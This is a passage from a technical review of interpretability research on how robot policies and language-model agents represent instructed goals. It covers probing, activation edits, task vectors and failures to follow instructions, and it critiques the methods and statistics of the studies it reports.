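When it names B, both signals sit on B, and the result is

$$\Delta_B=v_A-(v_B+P+I)$$

The instruction signal counts in favour of A in the first result and against A in the second, while everything else stays the same. Half the difference between the two results therefore isolates it:

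$$I=\tfrac12\,(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)$$

The average of the two results cancels $I$ and leaves the rest, which Ji and colleagues call $U$:

$$U=v_A-v_B-P$$

Because the image is identical in both runs, $I$ can contain only what the instruction changed. The method can't isolate $P$ in the same way, because the prior signal is always on B and so stays mixed with the difference in appearance between the objects. At layer 8 of OpenWAM, $I$ was on average about a twelfth as long as $U$ in held-out scenes.

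### Strengthening the signal without retraining

If the arm goes to the wrong object because $I$ is too weak, strengthening $I$ should redirect the arm. Ji and colleagues added 32 times $I$ to the patches of the requested object at layer 8 and left OpenWAM's weights unchanged. They tested this on 132 LIBERO-CF scenes, each with two candidate objects. The policy completed 5 of the requested tasks (3.8%) without the edit and 70 (53.0%) with it.

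A second edit targeted the prior instead. It subtracted an average direction, estimated from $U$, from the requested object and added it to the other one, roughly as if $P$ had changed places. The policy then completed 67 tasks (50.8%). With either edit, the policy still completed at least 131 of the 132 original tasks when instructed to do them.

These edits meet part of the standard for causal control, because changing an internal state moved the arm to a predicted object. But each time the policy planned its next movements, the researchers used the simulator's exact object outlines to choose which patches to edit. A strong edit to those patches might draw the arm there even if the policy had never located the requested object itself.

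The direction of the mark did come from the policy. Estimates of the average $I$ from two separate groups of scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction. So the unedited policy already responded to a request for an object in a similar way across scenes. Adding a random vector of the same size to the requested object would show how much the direction matters. Adding $I$ to the unrequested object should send the arm to that object.

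Ji and colleagues also studied when the instruction takes effect, using another world action model, Motus. They tested 87 sets of instructions. In each set, the instructions were for the same image and differed only slightly in wording, and only six sets produced a detectable difference in movement. Motus generates its movements in 20 denoising steps. In a small test on the responsive pairs, replacing the instruction's influence in the first step alone moved the action 95% of the way towards the other instruction's action, while replacing it in all the later steps moved the action only 13% of the way. The prompt likewise influenced FLUX.1's pictures mostly in the early steps.

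### Training the policy to mark the target

The team's more practical remedy, *linear decodability supervision*, adds a second training objective. Small linear classifiers use the policy's image activations at three layers to predict which parts of the picture show the requested object. Their errors are used to update both the classifiers and the policy, so the policy learns to make the target easy to decode from its activations. The researchers then remove the classifiers. For the new instructions, the method needs only outlines of the objects, not demonstrations of the arm carrying out the instructions.

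On the full LIBERO-CF benchmark, the results in percent before and after this training were as follows.

| Policy | Requested task completed | Original task completed instead | Standard LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1 → 65.1 | 80.9 → 11.4 | 94.0 → 89.2 |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 → 74.6 | 60.5 → 12.3 | 96.0 → 96.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3 → 29.8 | 48.1 → 28.9 | 89.0 → 88.2 |

Much of this improvement is on tasks for which the training had supplied outlines, though the objects were usually in slightly different positions. In a separate run, Ji and colleagues withheld all the outlines for some scenes. In those scenes, OpenWAM completed 49.6% of the requested tasks and InternW0-Δ completed 67.7%, so the policies had done more than memorize labelled images.

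Training demonstrations may leave the intended goal ambiguous, as they did in a test on a real robot. Every original demonstration showed the robot pressing a red button, with the instruction to press the red button, although green and blue buttons were also on the table. These demonstrations were consistent with both "press the button that the user names" and "press the red one". When asked for green or blue, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA failed all ten trials, and InternW0-Δ succeeded in four. All three succeeded every time after the additional training, which used outlines of the buttons but still included no demonstrations of pressing a green or blue one.

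The training seems to have strengthened the existing instruction signal rather than created a new one. At layer 8, in scenes without outlines, the average instruction signal became 4.2 times as long and kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Ji and colleagues also estimated the direction in the activations that best predicts which object the arm approaches. Along that direction, where positive values favour the requested object, $U$ measured −9.5 and $I$ measured 2.8 before the training. Their sum, −6.7, favours the original object. After the training, the values were −5.5 and 12.8, and their sum, 7.3, favours the requested object.

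In the most informative experiment, they transplanted the trained policy's layer 8 activations for the first camera image into the untrained policy. The untrained later layers then produced most of the improvement. In scenes without outlines, the transplant recovered 88% of the difference between the two policies in how strongly their first movements favoured the requested object. So the untrained policy's later layers could already act on a clear instruction signal, but its early layers supplied only a faint one. Similarly, the small image generators could draw small blue circles before ordinary requests could make them do it.

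The account is less certain from layer 14 onward, where the instruction signals before and after training had similarities of only 0.38 to 0.70. Training may have changed the signal's form in these layers as well as its strength.

### Why the two probing results differ

Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in policies that reached for something else. Ji and colleagues' probes averaged 51.5%, barely above chance, on a version of OpenWAM that mostly failed to follow instructions. The two sets of probes tested different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

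| | Jiang and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies probed | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | OpenWAM |
| Activations read | Average over the words of the instruction | One image patch at a time |
| Question for the probe | Which object does the instruction name? | Does this patch show the requested object or another candidate? |
| Test material | 60 simulated and 36 real combinations of scene and target | 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes |
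| Result without reliable instruction following | Close to 100% | 51.5%, where chance is 50% |

Unlike the probe of the words, which can succeed by recognising a name, the probe of the patches has to find the object the name refers to. Recognising objects in general isn't enough, because every object patch counts as the target under one instruction and as a distractor under another. A policy could therefore encode the word "milk" perfectly while its patch representations barely indicate that the milk carton is the target.

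In OpenWAM, a probe of the encoded instruction couldn't distinguish a policy that follows instructions from one that doesn't, because the text encoder stayed fixed during training and gives both policies the same encoding. The patch probe does distinguish them, and its accuracy averaged 77.5% in a version trained on demonstrations that pair one opening image with different instructions.

A score near chance doesn't mean that the patches contain no trace of the target, though. For one set of weights $w$ to rank the requested object above the other under both instructions, it has to satisfy

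$$w^{\top}(U+I)>0,\qquad w^{\top}(U-I)<0$$

and therefore $w^{\top}I>|w^{\top}U|$. When $U$ is much longer than $I$ and varies from scene to scene, no single $w$ may work for most scenes. Subtracting the activations for two instructions removes $U$ and reveals the faint signal, but a probe that sees one instruction at a time can't do this subtraction. This is probably why Ji and colleagues could find a usable $I$ where their probe found almost nothing. The explanation isn't certain, because the probe and the edits used versions of OpenWAM trained on different benchmarks.

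Ji and colleagues present their results as challenging the view that encoded targets don't affect behaviour. They cite Jiang and colleagues as finding encoded targets in world action models too, but Jiang and colleagues probed only the two vision-language-action models. Nobody has yet applied both probes and the edits to the same policy, which would show whether π0.5 also weakly marks the requested object as the target or encodes only the word for it.

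Even when a probe accurately decodes the instructed target, that may not predict success on a particular instruction. Within each of two versions of OpenWAM, the policy tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher probe accuracy, but the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.33, and with 15 scenes they could be due to chance.

### A goal or a habit?

*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of an unintended target. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with agents trained on a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and often left the coin behind. A robot that smoothly puts ketchup in the basket when asked for milk behaves in a way that fits this definition.

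But "pursuit" suggests more than a movement that a familiar scene triggers. If the arm is pursuing the ketchup, it should reach for the ketchup even after it has been moved, whereas a habit tied to the scene should produce much the same movement wherever the ketchup is.

Fang and colleagues removed the original object from one group of LIBERO-CF scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across three policies rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of runs, up from 39.0%. The arm had evidently been drawn to the original object itself, because removing that object would not have changed a movement triggered by the table or the background. The policies still failed most of the time, so the object's presence explains only some of the failures.

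In RoboFollow, Guo and colleagues swapped the positions of objects but kept the instructions the same. They scored the choice of target separately from the physical execution, and the scores below are for the choice of target.

| Policy | Attributes and actions, familiar layout | Objects swapped | Spatial relations, familiar layout | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 |
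| π0 | 95.6 | 77.5 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

When the instruction described an object by its colour, size or shape, both policies usually went to the object in its new place. When several objects looked alike and only a relation such as "to the left of" identified the target, π0 never chose correctly. Random choices would sometimes have been right, so π0 must have systematically favoured something else. It may have learned to link each sentence with a position on the table. π0 could not identify the task from the appearance of these scenes alone, so it had to use the instruction during training, but it could treat the whole sentence as a label for a movement.

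New combinations of familiar words were harder still. π0.5's score for attributes and actions fell from 100.0 to 32.4 when the layout stayed the same but the instruction combined attributes in new ways. On instructions with sequences, negation and conditions, such as "if A then do B else do C", its score fell from 84.1 to 33.6. Neither more demonstrations nor more paraphrases closed the gap in further tests on the attribute scenes. Training on scenes that can't be solved without the instruction therefore wasn't enough to make the policies combine the parts of an instruction.

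When Ji and colleagues edited OpenWAM to move the prior signal from one object to the other, the policy often picked up the newly marked object and finished the task, which a fixed sequence of movements couldn't do. The later layers seem to use the mark to identify the object to handle, then work out the movements for whichever object carries it. In this policy, habit therefore appears to determine which object gets the strongest mark, while the movements remain somewhat flexible.

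Calling this goal misgeneralisation is reasonable for picking up objects, if the term means only that a target guides the movement. The experiments don't test whether the arm would find a way round an obstacle or start again if someone moved the object. For π0 on spatial relations, a habit tied to positions explains the failures well enough.

### Instructions about how to act

All these tests concern what the robot should do, but people also want to tell a robot how to do it, for instance to grasp a carrot by its green end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested such instructions on five vision-language-action models, two of them designed to follow instructions better. They collected failed attempts at simulated tasks and had another model watch each failure and write a correction of one or two sentences. The policy then tried again from the same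 starting position with the correction, with a correction giving the opposite advice, or with no correction and a different random seed.

The three general-purpose policies recovered from 28.2% of 390 failures on a plain retry, 12.8% with the correction and 11.8% with the reversed advice. The two policies designed to follow instructions better recovered from 11.2%, 6.8% and 3.4% of 294 failures, respectively.

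The comparison with the plain retry is biased against the corrections, because the retry had a new seed while the corrected attempts reused the seed that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed advice avoids this problem. Good advice and its opposite had similar effects on recovery, with no statistically significant difference for any of the five policies, though a policy can follow good advice and still fail the task.

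Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In standard robot datasets, one instruction covers a whole episode, during which the arm approaches, grasps and carries an object. The policy can then use language to identify the task and rely on the camera for everything else. The researchers kept the demonstrations the same but gave each segment its own description of the movement. After extra training on these descriptions, the policies moved in the direction specified by a correction in about 84% of test episodes. The original policies did so in about 53%, as did policies given the same amount of extra training with the old instructions. Chance was 50%.

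This is a clear gain in sensitivity to the instruction, but it didn't consistently raise task success. Standard tasks may be poor tests of this gain, since a policy can often complete them without the extra advice. Park and colleagues therefore built SIMPLER-IN, in which only the instruction specifies what counts as success, such as the path to take around a transparent barrier or the part of an object to grasp. None of the policies, including those trained on the richer descriptions, followed these instructions reliably.

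## Language-model agents: reading a goal from behaviour and from activations

A robot policy's movements and activations are both evidence about its goal. An agent built on a language model usually also writes out its reasoning before it acts, and this text is a third kind of evidence.

### Finding the way to a goal square

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a navigation task. The prompt contains a text grid, with symbols for walls, the agent and a goal square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chooses one move at a time. Since the shortest routes are known, the researchers could mark every move as optimal or not.

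The agent's moves got worse as the grids grew from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and as walls filled more of each grid. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no detectable difference. A fixed habit, such as heading for one corner, would not have worked equally well after those changes.

In a harder version, a locked door blocks the route and the agent has to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 trials. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of trajectories, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

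Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent collects the key because of a prior from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The behaviour could also come from their prompt. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt described keys and doors and told the model to fetch the key first *if* a door blocked the path. An agent that collects the key anyway has acted on this nested instruction as if its condition were met. Deleting that passage, or calling the object a stone, would help separate the two explanations.

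The 75% figure also overstates the key's pull on the agent. Only about 3% of the moves were non-optimal, and on an open grid roughly two of the four directions usually bring the agent closer to the key, so many aimless mistakes would count as moves towards it. The agent picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some of the 17% may not have been detours. In another test with two equally short paths, one with a key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The natural comparison would be 50%, but the study doesn't report how often the agent chose that path without a key on it.

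The instructed goal evidently guided most of the agent's behaviour, and the key was at most an occasional extra target. Unlike the robot arms, which went for the ketchup instead of the milk, the agent did not abandon its goal for the key.

### What the probes found in the grid world

Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal inside the model by recording activations at a few formatting tokens just before and just after the reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a square contained from these activations and the square's coordinates. On 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear network got 75.7% of squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The resulting map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares often labelled as the goal, but the probe's best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal.

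A second probe predicted the next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from after it. From the fifth move onwards, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. Accuracy on the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The reasoning seems to shift these activations away from the layout and towards the next move.

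The evidence for long plans is modest. A probe on the early activations predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that had found only the general direction would also beat random guessing. Always repeating the predicted first move would be a better baseline.

Some apparent mistakes might be sensible moves on an inaccurate internal map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. But a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on almost any other map, and the study doesn't compare these results with maps decoded from unrelated grids. The real grid also accounted for more of the moves overall, about 87% compared with 82.5% for the decoded map.

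A more basic problem is that the probe finds the location of the goal *square*, which the prompt states. The model might encode that location just as well if the user had asked it to count the walls or to stay away from G. To find the instructed goal, researchers would need to mark two squares on the same grid and change only which one the instruction names, as the robot tests changed only the requested object.

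Arghal and colleagues also tried to control the agent by patching in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers always did, but that replaces everything the model has computed about the grid, which is close to giving it a different prompt. So although the map can be decoded, nobody has yet shown that the decoded state controls the moves.

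### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly overlapping team, examines whether such an agent fails because it misjudges its situation or because it doesn't act on what it has worked out. The team collected 3,194 decisions from the same model on one 9×9 grid with a key and a door.

Their most striking result is that the model can correctly report that a direction is blocked and still move that way. This result is based on three decisions, and the model gave its reports in separate queries from the ones in which it chose its moves. As with Gemma's English-only rule, the question itself may have prompted the model to check whether the way was blocked.

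A larger set of measurements supports the same conclusion. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose a move, and asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, every answer was correct. These questions did not cover the longer route, so the model could still have been wrong about it.

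The study also puts a number on the gap. Let $q$ be the probabilities that the probes assign to the possible states $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ be the estimated value, to the agent, of the state that move $a$ leads to. The belief-action gap of the chosen move is then

$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(s,a)]$$

If going right has an expected value of 2.47 and going up has 3.95, an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes became less certain about the state.

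This fall is hard to interpret because the researchers estimated $g$ from the agent's moves, separately for each condition. The estimate predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A value estimate that fits the moves better will tend to produce a smaller gap, whether or not the agent has become more consistent.

### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

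The forced choices also show that the agent's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the agent committed to its final move. The preference had almost always stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. In only 37% of decisions, though, did it stabilise before the text had mentioned any candidate move.

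Okcu and colleagues then gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence asserting that the second-favourite move was correct switched the choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was above 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

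Editing the activations had much less effect. The team edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing the whole state of those tokens at one layer worked in 20.8% of cases.

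The text and activation edits aren't directly comparable, so these results don't establish that the text controls the agent and the activations don't. The probe predicted *how strongly* the model favoured a move, while the activation edits tried to change *which* move it favoured. Activations that encode the model's confidence need not be a good place to change its choice. The text edits also affected much more of the model's computation, since new words affect every layer, whereas the activation edits left most of the original reasoning available to the model. Not every text edit worked, either. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning produced the intended move only 1% of the time.

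### Tasks as vectors

Other researchers have had more success at controlling what a language model does through its activations. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a compact vector can carry a task such as "give the opposite of this word". They extracted it in these steps:

1. They showed the model several words with their opposites, followed by a new word, and recorded the output of each attention head (one of the components that move information between positions).
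2. They shuffled the opposites, so that the examples no longer revealed the task.
3. They put the average output of one head from step 1 back into the model and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.
4. They kept the small set $\mathcal A$ of heads with the largest effects across many tasks and added up their average outputs $\bar a^{\,t}$ for task $t$:

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

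Here $\ell$ is the layer and $j$ is the head. Adding $v_t$ to a middle layer makes the model perform the task on a new word without examples or instructions. Across six tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8% on questions it could answer when given examples. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently found *task vectors* in 2023. Their method replaces the activation at the last token before the answer in a new prompt with the whole activation from the same position in the original prompt.

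These vectors are closer to a goal representation than a record of the goal square's location is, because they change what the model does. But they don't have to be readable. Todd and colleagues got nonsense when they converted the English-to-French vector directly into words, even though the vector made the model translate. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise describes function vectors that steer a model beyond what this decoding method can detect.

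Most of this work specifies tasks by examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions instead. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the 20 most important attention heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only four to seven in common. A model can therefore represent the same task through partly different heads depending on how the task is specified, and a probe or edit developed on one form of request may not work on the other.

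### Do task vectors combine?

If tasks combine as vectors, adding the vectors for two tasks should give the vector for doing both. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists. To build a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, they added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the vector for "copy the first item". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent.

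| Task for the last item in the list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from this task | Sum of the other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first letter as a capital | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise it | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Name the country's capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Put the verb in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Give the opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Translate it into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

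The sum sometimes works even better than examples do, and sometimes hardly works at all. These are also favourable cases, because choosing an item and transforming it are different kinds of operation with an obvious order. For many instructions, the order changes the result. Reversing "stone" and then capitalising the first letter gives "Enots", while capitalising the first letter and then reversing gives "enotS". A plain sum is the same in either order, so it loses this difference, as it lost the roles of the horse and the astronaut.

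According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), single vectors also fail on tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse, although they can carry either one alone.

Models may avoid the problem by not forming a vector for the whole task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models prompts that required a different operation on each of several words. The vector just before the answer restored only the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but did not restore the full ability on their own. When the task repeated one operation, a single vector often lasted for the whole answer.

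Li and colleagues also trained probes to identify the task. Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probes succeeded at nearly every formatting token, but activations from most of those tokens could not make the model do the task. The gap between decodability and causal control therefore also appears within a single prompt. The model can carry an identifiable trace of the task throughout and form the representation that drives its answer only when that representation is needed.

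With written instructions, the state seems to form earlier. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found it in OLMo-2 models at the end of the instruction, before the model had processed the question. Linear probes distinguished eight tasks more than 98% of the time. Transferring the state from two layers together had a larger effect than the two separate effects added up:

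$$f(x_i\cup x_j)\ge f(x_i)+f(x_j)$$

This is directly relevant to the 456 failed edits in the grid world, because if layers work together in this way, changing them one at a time can make an important state look irrelevant. However, the inequality concerns several layers that carry one instruction, not the combination of two instructions.

There is less evidence about nested instructions. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) swapped the activations of an instruction's key word, such as "color" for "animal" in a request to look up a value. Swapping them in early layers changed the answer, but swapping them after a certain depth did not. That depth was about the same when the model also had to give the first letter of the value. The two-step test changed only the word for the first step, so it doesn't show when or how the model represents the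 second. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that models sometimes compute the intermediate result of a two-step question and sometimes reach the answer with no detectable trace of it. Models also sometimes failed the combined question even when they could do each step.

Adding examples of the separate steps may lower accuracy on the combined task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), models did worse with more of these examples because they tended to match the question to one of the simple steps and do only that step instead of the whole task.

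Results are better for instructions that apply side by side, such as "be brief" and "answer in Spanish". A steering vector is a direction that pushes the model towards some behaviour. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that a standard kind of steering vector failed to combine with others, while a token trained to mean "and" did better than written instructions on new combinations. The later *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that simply adding the vectors works reliably if each is added at the right layer and strength, and works best when the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so some earlier failures may have been due to poor tuning. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the vectors fixed and trains gates that adjust their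 strength.

Success of this kind doesn't test binding, because brevity and Spanish both apply to the whole answer.

### Signals that an instruction will fail

Researchers can also look for signs that a model will miss a goal, rather than for the goal's content. In 2024, Juyeon Heo and colleagues identified a direction in language models' activations that predicted whether a response would comply with an instruction. The direction generalized to new tasks but not to new types of instruction, and it was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. Moving activations along it improved compliance somewhat.

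Okcu and colleagues ran a related test in their grid world, using the model's reports instead of its activations. They tried to predict when the agent would switch from an optimal choice to a worse one within three sentences. Predictions from the agent's recent choices scored 0.273, and adding its answers about the grid raised the score to 0.334, where random ranking scores 0.066 and perfect ranking scores 1. The answers therefore helped predict the switch to a worse choice, though they seldom changed when the choice did.

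A warning signal could be useful for monitoring even if we can't tell from it what the model is pursuing instead. Two agents heading confidently for different squares might produce the same signal. Heo and colleagues' direction also failed to carry over to new types of instruction, which suggests that it reflects how well the model handles familiar wordings rather than a general comparison between the request and the planned response.

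### Is part of the goal in the written reasoning?

The grid-world experiments show that the written reasoning affects the agent's next move, but not that it now contains part of the goal, as the text edits may suggest. In each of Okcu and colleagues' transplants, both decisions came from the same task, with the same goal. The borrowed reasoning changed the agent's next move, perhaps by describing a different position, but it never proposed a different destination.

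The model also had no access to its earlier reasoning. At each step it received the instructions, the current grid and whether it held the key, so anything it wrote could guide only one move. Because it could refer back to the prompt whenever necessary, it had little need to keep the goal in a stable internal state.

An agent may instead save a plan between steps. If the saved plan lists the key as the first target and later steps follow the plan, then the plan carries part of the goal, much as EPIC's fixed list of conditions did for image generation. The text would still be an incomplete record, because a preference can settle long before the agent writes it down.

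This affects how researchers should read goals from activations. A probe at a single token may find nothing because the model will form the relevant state later, from text it can still read. A probe that succeeds at the end of the reasoning may only be detecting a word the model has just written, so researchers should check that it outperforms a classifier that sees only the text. An edit to one layer may fail because the model can recover the original goal from the prompt or its notes.

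A better test would put a red square and a blue square on the grid and give the agent a saved plan. Researchers could change the destination in the prompt, in the plan or in the activations, one at a time, and see which change redirects the whole route and not just the next move. They could also compare "visit the red square, then the blue one" with the reverse order. Both requests include the same squares, so an agent whose internal state represented only the destinations could not tell which to visit first.
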